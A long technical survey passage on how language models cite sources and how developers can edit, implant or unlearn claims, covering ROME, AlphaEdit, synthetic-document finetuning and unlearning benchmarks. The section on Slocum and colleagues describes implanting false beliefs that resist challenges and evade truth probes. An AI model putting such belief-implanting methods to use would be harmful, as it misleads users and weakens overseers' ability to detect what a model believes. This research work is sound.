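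The results from *Cite Pretrain* show that a model can get a citation right and the answer wrong, or the reverse. In a preliminary test, a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and no extra pretraining answered 34.7% of trivia questions correctly, but 59.6% of its citations were right. Wikipedia titles are often easy to guess from a question's subject. In another case, a model gave the right date for the end of Copenhagen's basketball season but cited the Wikipedia article on Copenhagen, which doesn't contain the date.

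*EconCausal* (2025) found a similar gap in models without special citation training. It gave 19 models the settings of 68 published economics and finance results. A model's ability to name the paper wasn't consistently related to whether it predicted the direction of the effect correctly. With only 68 cases, the test could have missed a modest relationship. A model could also have predicted some results by reasoning.

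The order in which the model writes also limits what a citation can do. Source-aware training teaches it to give an answer r to a question q, then an identifier c:

$$P(r, c \mid q) = P(r \mid q)\; P(c \mid r, q)$$

If a journal retracts A, the developer could remove A's identifier from the list of permitted citations. That changes only the second factor, so the model would give the same answer with the same probability, then cite another document. In a long answer, the new citation could affect the sentences after it. The result would be acceptable if the new citation were an independent paper B, but the method doesn't ensure this.

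Removing A's text and retraining is more thorough, but active indexing makes this harder because the training data would also contain many generated questions and answers that restate A's findings. The developer would have to remove those too, though the titles make them easy to find.

A learned citation is still useful because it gives the reader a document to check. Showing that the document caused the answer requires estimating its influence or retraining the model without it. *Context or Knowledge* found a link between a model's reports of its source and how it produced the answer, but only for text in the prompt. Nobody appears to have shown such a link for a document learned in training.

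### An experiment on withdrawn identifiers

An experiment could test whether identifiers help a model revise its claims. Researchers would train a model on invented documents with identifiers, including some documents that openly reuse another's data. They would then train it on a notice that document A has been withdrawn. The notice should give A's identifier without repeating its claims, since otherwise the model could learn to avoid the claims directly. Afterwards they would ask about the claims, without requesting citations:

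| What supports the claim | Correct response to the notice |
|---|---|
| A alone | Stop asserting it |
| A and an independent document B | Keep it, with less confidence |
| A and a document that reuses A's data | Stop asserting it |
| An inference that needs both A and C | Stop asserting it |
| C alone | No change |

A second model, trained on the same documents and notice but without identifiers in the documents, would show how much of any change came from general caution. A third, trained without A or anything based on its data, would show roughly what the first model should now assert. The questions should also test whether the model still reasons from the claims.

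The model would have to get from the identifier to the claims, which is difficult. Krasheninnikov and colleagues relate some of their results to the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". A model trained with active indexing seems the better candidate because forward text teaches the step from identifier to claim, while placing identifiers after claims teaches only the reverse. Real retractions suggest that the link can easily fail. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* raises the possibility that models store news of a retraction in a form they seldom retrieve when given the article's title and abstract.

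Neither Khalifa's team nor Huang's ran this experiment, and no one else appears to have published it. The tag experiment comes closest, but in it a source's record affected what the model learned from later statements, whereas a withdrawal has to affect claims the model has already learned. Researchers could adapt the experiment by training a model on tagged definitions, revealing only afterwards that one tag is unreliable, and checking whether the model still relies on the definitions with that tag.

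## Rewriting a claim in the weights

Nobody has yet shown that training on a retraction notice makes a model drop the claims it learned from the retracted paper. A developer who already knows which claim is wrong can use knowledge editing, a more direct method that alters a small part of the network and takes far less computation than retraining it.

### How ROME changes a claim

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes how Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) rewrites a claim. ROME changes W, the second of an MLP's two weight matrices, in a layer identified by causal tracing. It treats W as a key-value memory like the one-fact memory described earlier, except that the key k represents only the subject, such as the name of a drug, instead of a whole question. The value holds the information the layer retrieves about that subject.

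Suppose someone wants the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris. ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the key k<sub>*</sub> by running the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short pieces of random text and averaging the activations that feed into W at the last token of the name.
2. It searches for a value v<sub>*</sub> that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", because the same value also has to preserve what else the model knows about the building.
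3. It writes the pair into the weights.

The third step is a single formula:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The first bracket is the memory's current error, and ROME corrects all of it at once, so the new matrix returns exactly v<sub>*</sub> for the key k<sub>*</sub>. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia, describes which keys are common in ordinary text. ROME uses it to reduce the change along directions shared by many other subjects.

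An example with two-number keys shows what C does. The edited subject has the key (0.8, 0.6), and another subject has the key (1, 0). Without C, the other subject's value would shift by 80% of the intended change, because the keys overlap by 0.8. If ordinary text uses the first number much more than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, ROME reduces this side effect to 38% but doesn't remove it.

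### Four tests of an edit

Meng and colleagues built a benchmark called CounterFact, which contains 21,919 false claims to write into a model. Most later studies use its three main tests, and some add a fourth:

- Success: for the edited prompt, the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- Paraphrase: it does the same when the prompt uses different words.
- Unrelated facts: it still prefers the old answer for similar subjects where that answer is true. After an edit that makes Pierre Curie's field medicine, Robert Millikan should still be a physicist.
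- Ripple: claims that follow from the edited one change too.

The first results looked very good. On GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ROME scored well on the first three tests, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of one layer damaged the unrelated facts:

| | Success | Paraphrase | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
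| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The success test is fairly weak, since it compares only two answers. A model could pass even if it gives both a tiny probability and writes something else.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues found that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A developer who edited the claim that a drug lowers blood pressure might find that the model still names the drug when a user asks for medicines that lower blood pressure.

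### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one claim at a time, and its designers meant it mainly as a research tool. Their next method, MEMIT, edits many claims together and spreads the changes over several layers. In the form that Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give for edits made in sequence, MEMIT adds this matrix to W:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = R K_1^{\top}\left(K_0K_0^{\top} + K_pK_p^{\top} + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

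K<sub>1</sub> contains the keys of the new edits, K<sub>p</sub> those of earlier edits, and K<sub>0</sub> those of claims that should stay the same. R is the current error on the new edits. The formula balances correcting that error against limiting the disturbance to everything else, and the disturbance builds up over many rounds of edits.

AlphaEdit tries to avoid the compromise by using a matrix P that removes from the edit every direction that the keys in K<sub>0</sub> use:

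$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R K_1^{\top} P\left(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\right)^{-1}$$

The remaining edit has no effect on those keys, which Fang and colleagues present as a guarantee that the preserved claims won't change. They estimate K<sub>0</sub> from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover claims outside that sample. It is also approximate, because ordinary text uses nearly every direction a little, and AlphaEdit treats those it uses very little as unused.

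Protecting some keys can increase the side effects on others. If (1, 0) is the only protected key in the two-number example, AlphaEdit can change only how W responds to the second number. The protected subject's value then doesn't shift at all. But correcting the whole error through a number that is only 0.6 in the edited key takes a larger change, and an unprotected subject with the key (0, 1) would shift by 167% of the intended amount, compared with 115% under ROME. (This leaves out the term I, which keeps AlphaEdit's changes somewhat smaller.)

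Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits in sequence to Llama 3 8B and tested it on CounterFact:

| | Success | Paraphrase | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

AlphaEdit did much better than the earlier methods, though it still lost more than 20 percentage points on unrelated facts. The model also matters, since MEMIT succeeded with 98.6% of the same kind of edits on the older GPT-J.

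Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*, closely matched these scores at 2,000 edits and then kept going. The success rate fell sharply in all four models they tested:

| | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

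A model that chose at random between the old and new answers would score 50%. GPT-J's recovery is strange, since it is hard to see why another 5,000 edits would repair a damaged model. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. The close agreement between the four models at 5,000 edits should probably be doubted for the same reason.

Editing also harmed general abilities. After 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's score on a reading comprehension test had fallen from above 0.8 to below 0.1 (out of 1). The model also became worse at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe.

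AlphaEdit didn't work well on every kind of model. After 2,000 edits, the success rate was 99.8% for Qwen2.5-3B but only 48.9% for Phi-3 and 45.3% for Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the design of the networks caused the difference. Gemma 2, for instance, rescales the output of each MLP, so a change to W doesn't carry through as simply as the formula assumes.

Their most worrying result was that the edited models often wrote incoherent text, even at 2,000 edits, where the success scores were excellent. A flaw in the published code for generating text was partly responsible. Working around it helped the unedited models but not the edited ones, and the researchers couldn't determine whether the editing or some other flaw caused the remaining incoherence. Either way, a test that only compares two probabilities would not reveal the problem.

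Retractions could realistically require this many edits. Making just one edit for each of the roughly 12,200 retracted papers that Gracia estimated to be in peS2o would take more edits than the longest sequence Suresh and Hariharan tried.

### What else should change

If a model stops asserting that the drug lowers blood pressure, it should also become less confident that the drug reduces strokes. A ripple test checks for this, but scoring one requires knowing what the right consequences are. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often unclear. They list 12 problems, which fall into three groups.

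Five problems concern what an edit is supposed to achieve. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both something else. An edit that denies a claim specifies even less. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the edit doesn't specify where she lives instead. Similarly, a drug that doesn't lower blood pressure might raise it or have no effect. A person who heard that the Space Needle was in London would also want to know who said so, but edit requests leave out context, including the source of the new claim and the evidence for it.

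A second group of three problems concerns benchmarks. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change one's credence that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. Many benchmark claims are too vague to be plainly true or false. Almost all benchmarks also test replacing true claims with false ones, and Hase and colleagues cite earlier work that found this easier than correcting a model's mistakes. High scores on CounterFact may therefore overstate how well editing corrects mistakes.

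The remaining four problems are about whether models have editable beliefs. A model trained on many authors may imitate all of them instead of holding one view, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. Pretraining also never teaches a model to revise its beliefs when the world changes, so there is little reason to expect a few more steps of similar training to produce a sensible revision. Confidence is hard to edit too, because a model could express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by writing that it is 80% sure, and an edit might change one without the other.

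To get a test with definite right answers, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world. They took people and things from Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them, in which some facts made others more likely. For example, where a person studied affected their occupation. They trained a small language model on these sentences and gave the same data to a Bayesian program that could calculate exactly what to believe after each edit:

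$$p(\text{occupation}) = \sum_{\text{school}} p(\text{occupation} \mid \text{school})\; p(\text{school})$$

Suppose an edit raises a model's credence that a woman studied at school X to 0.95 and leaves 0.05 on Y, the school it favored before the edit. If 40% of people from X and 2% of those from Y are politicians, the model's credence that she is a politician should be 0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 0.38.

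The researchers made 5,000 such edits to the language model. They used a small fine-tuning update that other studies had found about as effective as ROME. In some cases, the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a second question about the same subject. The table shows how often the model agreed with the Bayesian program in those cases:

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
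|---|---|---|
| The edited claim | 90% | 100% |
| A claim that should change as a result | 97% | 1% |
| The same question about another subject | 91% | 90% |

The edits always worked on the claim itself and did little damage elsewhere, so they would have done well on the tests of success and unrelated facts. But the model almost never carried the change through to the claim's consequences. For those consequences, the average gap between the model's probability and the Bayesian one grew from 0.34 to 0.59. The model didn't even become more likely to call the edited sentence true when the prompt put it as "this sentence is true".

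The model had only 83 million parameters, and Hase and colleagues say that a larger one might do better. The artificial world is also simpler than the real one. A person's school fully determines how likely each occupation is, so the Bayesian program doesn't use what the training sentences reported about that particular person's work. A real reader with good evidence that someone was a film producer would be right to keep believing it after learning that the person went to a different university, just as a reader of papers A and B should keep believing claim Z when only A is retracted. The 1% figure therefore measures failure in a world where the consequences should follow. In a real model, some failures to change would be correct, and a ripple test could identify them only if someone had recorded what each claim rests on.

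### Editing compared with prompts and synthetic documents

Editing formulas aren't the only way to give a model a new claim. Slocum and colleagues compared three methods, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote a story of several paragraphs for each false claim, with background, supporting reasoning and possible implications, and then tried to make the model believe it:

- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 persuasive instructions, and the researchers placed the most effective one in the model's context.
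- Editing: they broke the story into short claims and used AlphaEdit to write these into the weights.
- Synthetic documents: a language model wrote 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, in which the claim was true. The researchers fine-tuned the model on them, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The 24 claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Kind of claim | Example |
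|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

The first tests measured generality, or whether the model used a claim when it wasn't asked about it directly. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompting and synthetic documents passed these tests for most claims, and AlphaEdit mostly failed.

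The two successful methods differed in how well the claim held up when challenged. The researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on synthetic documents gave up some of the egregious claims but usually kept the others, often defending them with details from the invented story.

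Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens made little difference either, and the model changed its position partway through in at most about 10% of cases. In one answer, it gave 350°F as the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

The third set of tests used probes on the model's internal representations. A probe trained to separate ordinary true statements from false ones usually classed the implanted claims as true and the original claims as false, whether the model had been prompted with the implanted claims or trained on synthetic documents. For a harder test, the researchers put 20 false and 20 true claims into a smaller model and trained new probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

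A probe that can distinguish an implanted claim from a genuine one doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted claim. The probe may have detected traces of the synthetic documents' style, which included words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

The plausibility of a claim had a large effect on how well it took hold. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave the false answer explained around 60% of the variation. This is fairly encouraging for corrections, since a true correction will often be plausible to start with, but less so for retracting a claim that hundreds of other documents still repeat.

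AlphaEdit did poorly partly because of the task. It needs each claim in the form of a short subject, an old answer and a new answer, and a story doesn't fit that form well. For example, "The amendment passed by 52% to 48%" is too vague without its context. If the editor adds the context before the subject, or between the subject and the answer, the key no longer represents just the subject. Giving AlphaEdit more versions of each claim didn't reliably improve it. The comparison may understate how well editing works for a simple fact with a single replacement.

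Synthetic documents have their own drawbacks. Each set came to about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 per claim with the model the researchers mostly used. Models trained this way also tended to mention the claim when it wasn't relevant. After training on a false story about a drug for a nerve disease, a model might mention the drug to someone who asked about careers in health policy. The researchers reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by mixing in web pages and starting each synthetic document with a short tag that the model wasn't trained to predict.

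Much of the method's strength seems to come from variety. With the number of documents held at 40,000, making them more varied made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved performance on indirect ones. The claim's apparent source hardly mattered. The model learned the claim about equally well whether the researchers rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. A source's record did affect learning a little in the tag experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but there the model could learn from the training data which tag was reliable.

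### Documents that admit to being false

The warnings that Slocum and colleagues put in training documents weakened belief mainly in the most outlandish claims. The short version, at the top of every synthetic document, said that the document was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the story and pointed out which parts were untrue, but it too made little or no difference to belief in the more plausible claims.

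The researchers tried a more conspicuous notice, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and got much the same result. They also replaced the documents with conversations and put the warning in either the user's question or the assistant's answer. Again, the warning reduced belief only in the egregious claims.

Instructing the model to pretend did work in conversations. The researchers trained it on conversations that began by stating that a set of claims was false and that the assistant must pretend otherwise. When they removed this instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model didn't believe the claims, whether plausible or egregious. Telling the model to pretend that a document was true was less effective. It prevented belief in the egregious claims and weakened belief on a demanding test, but only the conversations prevented belief in every kind of claim. Slocum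 and colleagues suggest that the conversations trained the model to play a role without changing its normal answers. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

In Gracia's test, by contrast, the larger models nearly always followed a label in the prompt that marked the corrected law. A model can apparently use a warning in its prompt and still learn a claim from a training document that carries a warning.

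This may not apply as strongly to retracted papers, because the synthetic collections repeated each claim in tens of thousands of documents. A single paper would have a much weaker effect, whether or not it was marked "retracted". Still, removing the text from the training data would be a safer way to keep a model from learning the paper's claims than adding a retraction notice.

### An edit without a reason

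An edit request consists of a subject, a relation and a new answer. It has no field for the reason, which causes problems with even the simplest retractions in the drug example.

If a journal retracts only paper A, the claim about blood pressure should stay unchanged, because paper B still supports it independently. The editor can learn this only from outside the model, because the edit request doesn't mention papers and the weights don't list them.

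If the journal retracts C, the model should neither assert nor deny that lower blood pressure reduces strokes, so there is no new answer to write in. ROME requires a replacement, so the editor would have to choose something like "unknown", which is a claim about the state of research and may itself be false. The editor would also have to reconsider Z, but the editing method would not identify it. The method calculates a change only for the keys it receives, and Z is included only if someone has already worked out that it depended on C.

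Training on synthetic documents makes this easier in one respect, because the documents can explain why a claim has changed and what follows from the change. But the writer has to know those consequences first. The stories that Slocum and colleagues used already included some implications, which may account for part of the generality they measured. For a retraction, the writer would need a list of the affected claims, like the one that the labels in an assumption-based truth maintenance system provide.

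Undoing an edit raises the same difficulty. Suppose a developer edits the claim about blood pressure after both A and B are retracted, and a new trial later supports the original claim. If she kept the matrix that ROME added, she can subtract it to undo the edit. As with the logged changes to the one-fact memory, this works cleanly only if no later edit has an overlapping key.

Without such a log, she might still find some evidence in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of a ROME edit to help identify the edited layer, and the edited matrix to help identify the relation, such as a drug's effect. This could show her that someone had rewritten a claim about the drug, but not that they did so because A and B were retracted.

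## Removing a source's influence from a trained model

Unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on a particular source. When a paper is retracted, this has one clear advantage over knowledge editing, which replaces a specific claim with a new one. The developer doesn't have to list every claim the model took from the paper or decide what should replace each one.

### What counts as removal

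Training involves chance, such as the order in which a program shuffles the documents, so the same data can produce many different models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore define removal in terms of probabilities. Let D be the documents that should stay and d the one that should go. Unlearning is exact if

$$P(\text{model} \mid \text{train on } D \text{ and } d,\ \text{then unlearn } d) = P(\text{model} \mid \text{train on } D)$$

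Nobody can tell from a finished model alone whether a source's influence has been removed, because different training data can produce the same weights, as they did in the one-fact memory. Bourtoule and colleagues conclude that the evidence must come from the procedure that produced the model.

The definition requires removing the source's influence, which doesn't always mean removing its claims. If paper B independently reports that the drug lowers blood pressure, a model that has properly unlearned paper A should still output that claim. A test that only checks whether the model no longer outputs the withdrawn paper's findings would count this correct answer as a failure. It would also pass a model that answered "I don't know" to every question, although that model would be useless and nothing like one trained on the remaining documents.

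### Retraining a tenth of the model

Training again from scratch without the document meets the definition automatically, but a large model costs far too much to retrain after every retraction. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to repeat less of the work:

1. Divide the training data at random into equal parts, called shards, with each document in only one.
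2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between them.
3. Within each shard, add the data in slices, and save a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. Combine the models' predictions, for example by majority vote.

To remove a document with SISA, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the copy saved before training on the document's slice. The one-fact memory also required retraining from a saved copy, but with SISA the developer has much less later training to repeat.

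Suppose there are a million documents in 10 equal shards. Removing one document means retraining on the other 99,999 in its shard, about 10% of the data. If the developer saves up K removals and handles them together, any given shard escapes all of them with probability 0.9<sup>K</sup>, so she should expect to retrain on a share of about 1 − 0.9<sup>K</sup>:

| Documents removed together | Expected share of the data to retrain on |
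|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 96% |

The savings nearly disappear by 30 removals, which fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that SISA helps only when there are fewer than about three removals per shard. Removing a backlog of thousands of retracted papers, like the one in peS2o, would affect every shard. Dividing each shard into 10 slices reduces the expected retraining for one removal from 10% of a full training run to 7%, and no number of slices can reduce it by more than a third.

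Sharding can also make predictions worse, because each model learns from much less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on classifiers, mostly of images. With 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on two easy tasks. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs, the share of photographs with the right answer among the model's top five guesses fell by about 19 percentage points, and retraining was only 1.36 times faster. Starting every shard from a model already trained on other data closed most of this kind of gap, but then nothing can remove what that starting model learned.

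These problems would probably be worse for a language model. The developer would have to run all 10 models to answer each question. A claim derived from two papers would also be harder to learn if the papers were in different shards, because no single model would have trained on both.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the guarantee covers only removal requests that don't depend on the published model. If people ask for deletions after seeing what the model writes, the developer needs shards chosen independently of one another and other changes to the method. This restriction matters less for retractions than for privacy, because journals normally retract papers for reasons unrelated to any model.

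### Training in reverse

Most unlearning methods for language models do not guarantee exact removal. They fine-tune the finished model on the documents to be removed, called the forget set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training update to make the text in the forget set less probable.

The one-fact memory shows what can go wrong. After training on two papers that report the same result in the same words, it returns 0.75v. Without one of them it would return 0.5v, so that is the target. Each step of gradient ascent, if it is the same size as a training step, makes the memory's error half as large again:

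| Steps of gradient ascent | What the memory returns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75v |
| 1 | 0.63v |
| 2 | 0.44v |
| 3 | 0.16v |
| 4 | −0.27v |

The memory passes the target during the second step and keeps going, because nothing in the calculation identifies 0.5v as the place to stop.

Gradient ascent can cause a similar failure in language models, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The loss it maximizes has no upper limit, and the gradient stays roughly the same size even after the model gives the unwanted answer almost no probability, so each further step still moves the weights. They tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns invented biographies of 200 authors and then has to forget some of them. The model's performance on other tasks quickly fell to zero, and it wrote gibberish.

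One remedy is to train at the same time on a retain set, which is text the model should still handle well. Gradient difference does this with each step:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\, w_r \nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \eta\, w_f \nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

The L terms are the usual prediction losses on the two sets, η is the learning rate, and w<sub>r</sub> and w<sub>f</sub> weight the retain and forget losses. The step lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set.

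Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting part. It minimises

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where x is a question from the forget set, y is the answer to forget, and p<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that the model gave this answer before unlearning. The constant β controls how soon the pressure eases. If ρ is the ratio in the inner brackets, the gradient is the same as for gradient ascent except for a factor of 2ρ<sup>β</sup>/(1 + ρ<sup>β</sup>). With β = 1, the factor starts at 1, drops to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and drops to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. Training therefore mostly leaves an answer alone once the model has stopped giving it.

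Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the model collapses exponentially more slowly under NPO. They also report that NPO-based methods were the first to get reasonable results when forgetting half of the TOFU data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. Developers usually add a retain term to NPO as well.

Neither objective refers to the model that retraining would have produced, because both are meant to avoid retraining. This is a problem when a paper in the retain set supports the same claim as a paper in the forget set. If the two papers use the same words and have equal weight, the two terms of gradient difference cancel and the model doesn't change. If their weights differ, training keeps pushing the claim's probability in one direction. In both cases, the model doesn't settle on what it would have learned from the remaining paper alone.

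### Unlearning the claims of retracted papers

*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, August 2026) introduces SciUnlearn, a benchmark that tests these methods on published research. Its papers come from Dolma, a public collection of text used to train OLMo models. One part of the benchmark covers computer science, one covers medicine, and one consists of 141 claims from 91 papers that journals have since retracted.

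GPT-5 extracted the claims and wrote up to eight questions about each, in four formats: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and judging whether a stated reason explains an assertion. The researchers used OLMo 3 7B to validate the questions, then divided them into two sets that cover the same claims in different ways. They trained a model to forget the answers in one set and tested it on both. If the model had lost what it learned from the paper, it should do worse on both sets. If it had only learned to avoid certain answers, it might do worse only on the set used in training.

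The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers to questions about the retracted papers. NPO here includes a retain term. The last two columns give results for questions about papers that the retracted ones cited and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Unlearning | First set | Second set | Cited papers | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | None | 87.9 | 84.6 | 87.3 | 58.8 |
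| OLMo | Gradient difference, first set | 44.6 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.9 |
| OLMo | NPO, first set | 62.8 | 75.1 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| OLMo | Gradient difference, second set | 54.9 | 44.1 | 68.3 | 56.0 |
| OLMo | NPO, second set | 85.6 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama | None | 84.6 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 64.8 |
| Llama | Gradient difference, first set | 67.9 | 75.4 | 85.0 | 64.7 |
| Llama | NPO, first set | 33.1 | 12.8 | 66.2 | 51.1 |
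| Llama | Gradient difference, second set | 80.3 | 59.2 | 87.0 | 63.4 |
| Llama | NPO, second set | 44.4 | 1.8 | 80.8 | 56.4 |

Forgetting was mostly limited to the set of questions used in training. When OLMo trained on the first set with gradient difference, its score fell by 43 percentage points on that set but by only 6 on the second. Loss on the right answers likewise rose by 3.53 for the questions used in training and by 0.15 for the other questions about the same claims. The computer science results were similar.

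In one clear exception, training OLMo on the second set with gradient difference also lowered its score on the first set by 33 points. But its score on the cited papers fell by 19 points, so the training also removed knowledge that it wasn't meant to remove.

Training Llama 3 8B with NPO on either set greatly lowered its scores on both. Its MMLU score also fell, by about 14 points in one run and 8 in the other. Its scores on a test of school science barely changed, but the MMLU drop was large enough that the lower scores on the two sets can't all count as the removal of particular claims.

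Some of Llama's scores are also too low to be explained by ignorance. A model that had never seen the papers could guess half of the true-or-false questions right, and about a quarter of the multiple-choice ones. A score of 1.8% suggests that the training taught the model to avoid the right answers, or to reply in a form that the scoring rejects. The model got 96% of the questions about other details of the retracted papers right, so it could still answer questions in these formats. Avoiding the right answer to a true-or-false question means asserting the opposite, which a retraction seldom justifies.

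The benchmark doesn't include a model trained without the 91 papers. Such a model might still answer some questions correctly from other sources, but the benchmark counts every lower score on the two sets as better. The finding about transfer is more reliable than the individual scores, because properly removing a paper should affect both sets in much the same way, whatever the right score is.

It is also unclear how much the models learned these claims from the papers. OLMo gave much higher probability to the benchmark's answers than to answers based on papers from 2025, which weren't in Dolma. This suggests that it had trained on the material, though choosing questions it could answer may have widened the gap. The paper reports no similar check for Llama. It is inconsistent about whether these runs changed all the weights or trained only a small set of added ones. Neither model had more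 than about 8 billion parameters.

These results give developers little reason to think they can remove a retracted paper's claims from a model by training it to give wrong answers to questions about them. A larger model or a newer method might do better.

### Keeping sources separate from the start

A developer can avoid much of this difficulty if she decides before training which sources she may later need to remove. She can then keep them out of the main weights, or train a separate set of weights on them.

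Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built the system in *SILO Language Models* to reduce the legal risk of using copyrighted text. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model only on text that is out of copyright or has a permissive licence, and put riskier text, such as news and recent books, in a datastore. The datastore is a searchable collection of text that the model consults as it writes.

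In the version that worked best, the datastore has an entry for every token of the stored text. The entry pairs that token with a list of numbers representing the words before it. When the model is about to write a word, a search program finds the entries whose preceding words are most like the current text, and the system combines their next tokens with the model's own prediction:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{store}}(y \mid x)$$

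Suppose the model alone gives the next word a probability of 0.1, the datastore gives it 0.9, and λ is 0.5. The combined probability is 0.5. If someone deletes the passages that produced the 0.9, the datastore's share of the prediction then comes from the next closest passages, and the deleted ones have no further effect.

The developer can remove a single document, or even a single sentence, from the datastore without retraining the model. Deleting a stored paper also removes most claims the model might have inferred from it, because the model's weights were never trained on the paper. The developer would have to delete copies and press coverage elsewhere in the datastore separately.

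Min and colleagues tested removal with the seven Harry Potter books. They measured how well the system predicted each book with and without the other six in the datastore. Average perplexity (lower is better) was 12.9 with the other books, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 for the model with no datastore. Removing the books took away most of the datastore's benefit, and the small advantage that remained presumably came from other fiction in the datastore.

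Across eight kinds of text, most of them unlike its training data, the model's average perplexity was 19.0 on its own and 12.0 with a datastore. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on riskier text, scored 11.3. Each test used a datastore of the same kind of text as the test, which favoured the system. The system was considerably slower than an ordinary model, and its largest datastores had a billion entries of 2,048 numbers each.

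The weights retain what the model learned from permissively licensed text, and a paper's licence doesn't indicate whether the paper is sound. Many scientific papers are free to reuse, and some will be retracted. To use this design for retractions, a developer would have to put research papers in the datastore regardless of their licence. Even then, the model might already have learned the same claim from a permissively licensed web page.

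FlexOlmo gives each dataset its own weights instead. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router that chooses which ones process each token. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe how to train the experts separately:

1. Train an ordinary model on public text.
2. Give a copy to each organisation that owns a private dataset. The organisation adds a second set of MLPs and trains only these, along with a list of numbers that tells the router when to use them. Everything from the public model stays fixed.
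3. Put all the experts into one network, with the public model's MLPs as one of them.

Keeping the public model fixed gives the experts a common reference point, so they work together even though they were trained separately. To remove a dataset, the developer deletes its expert and the matching numbers in the router, which doesn't require retraining either.

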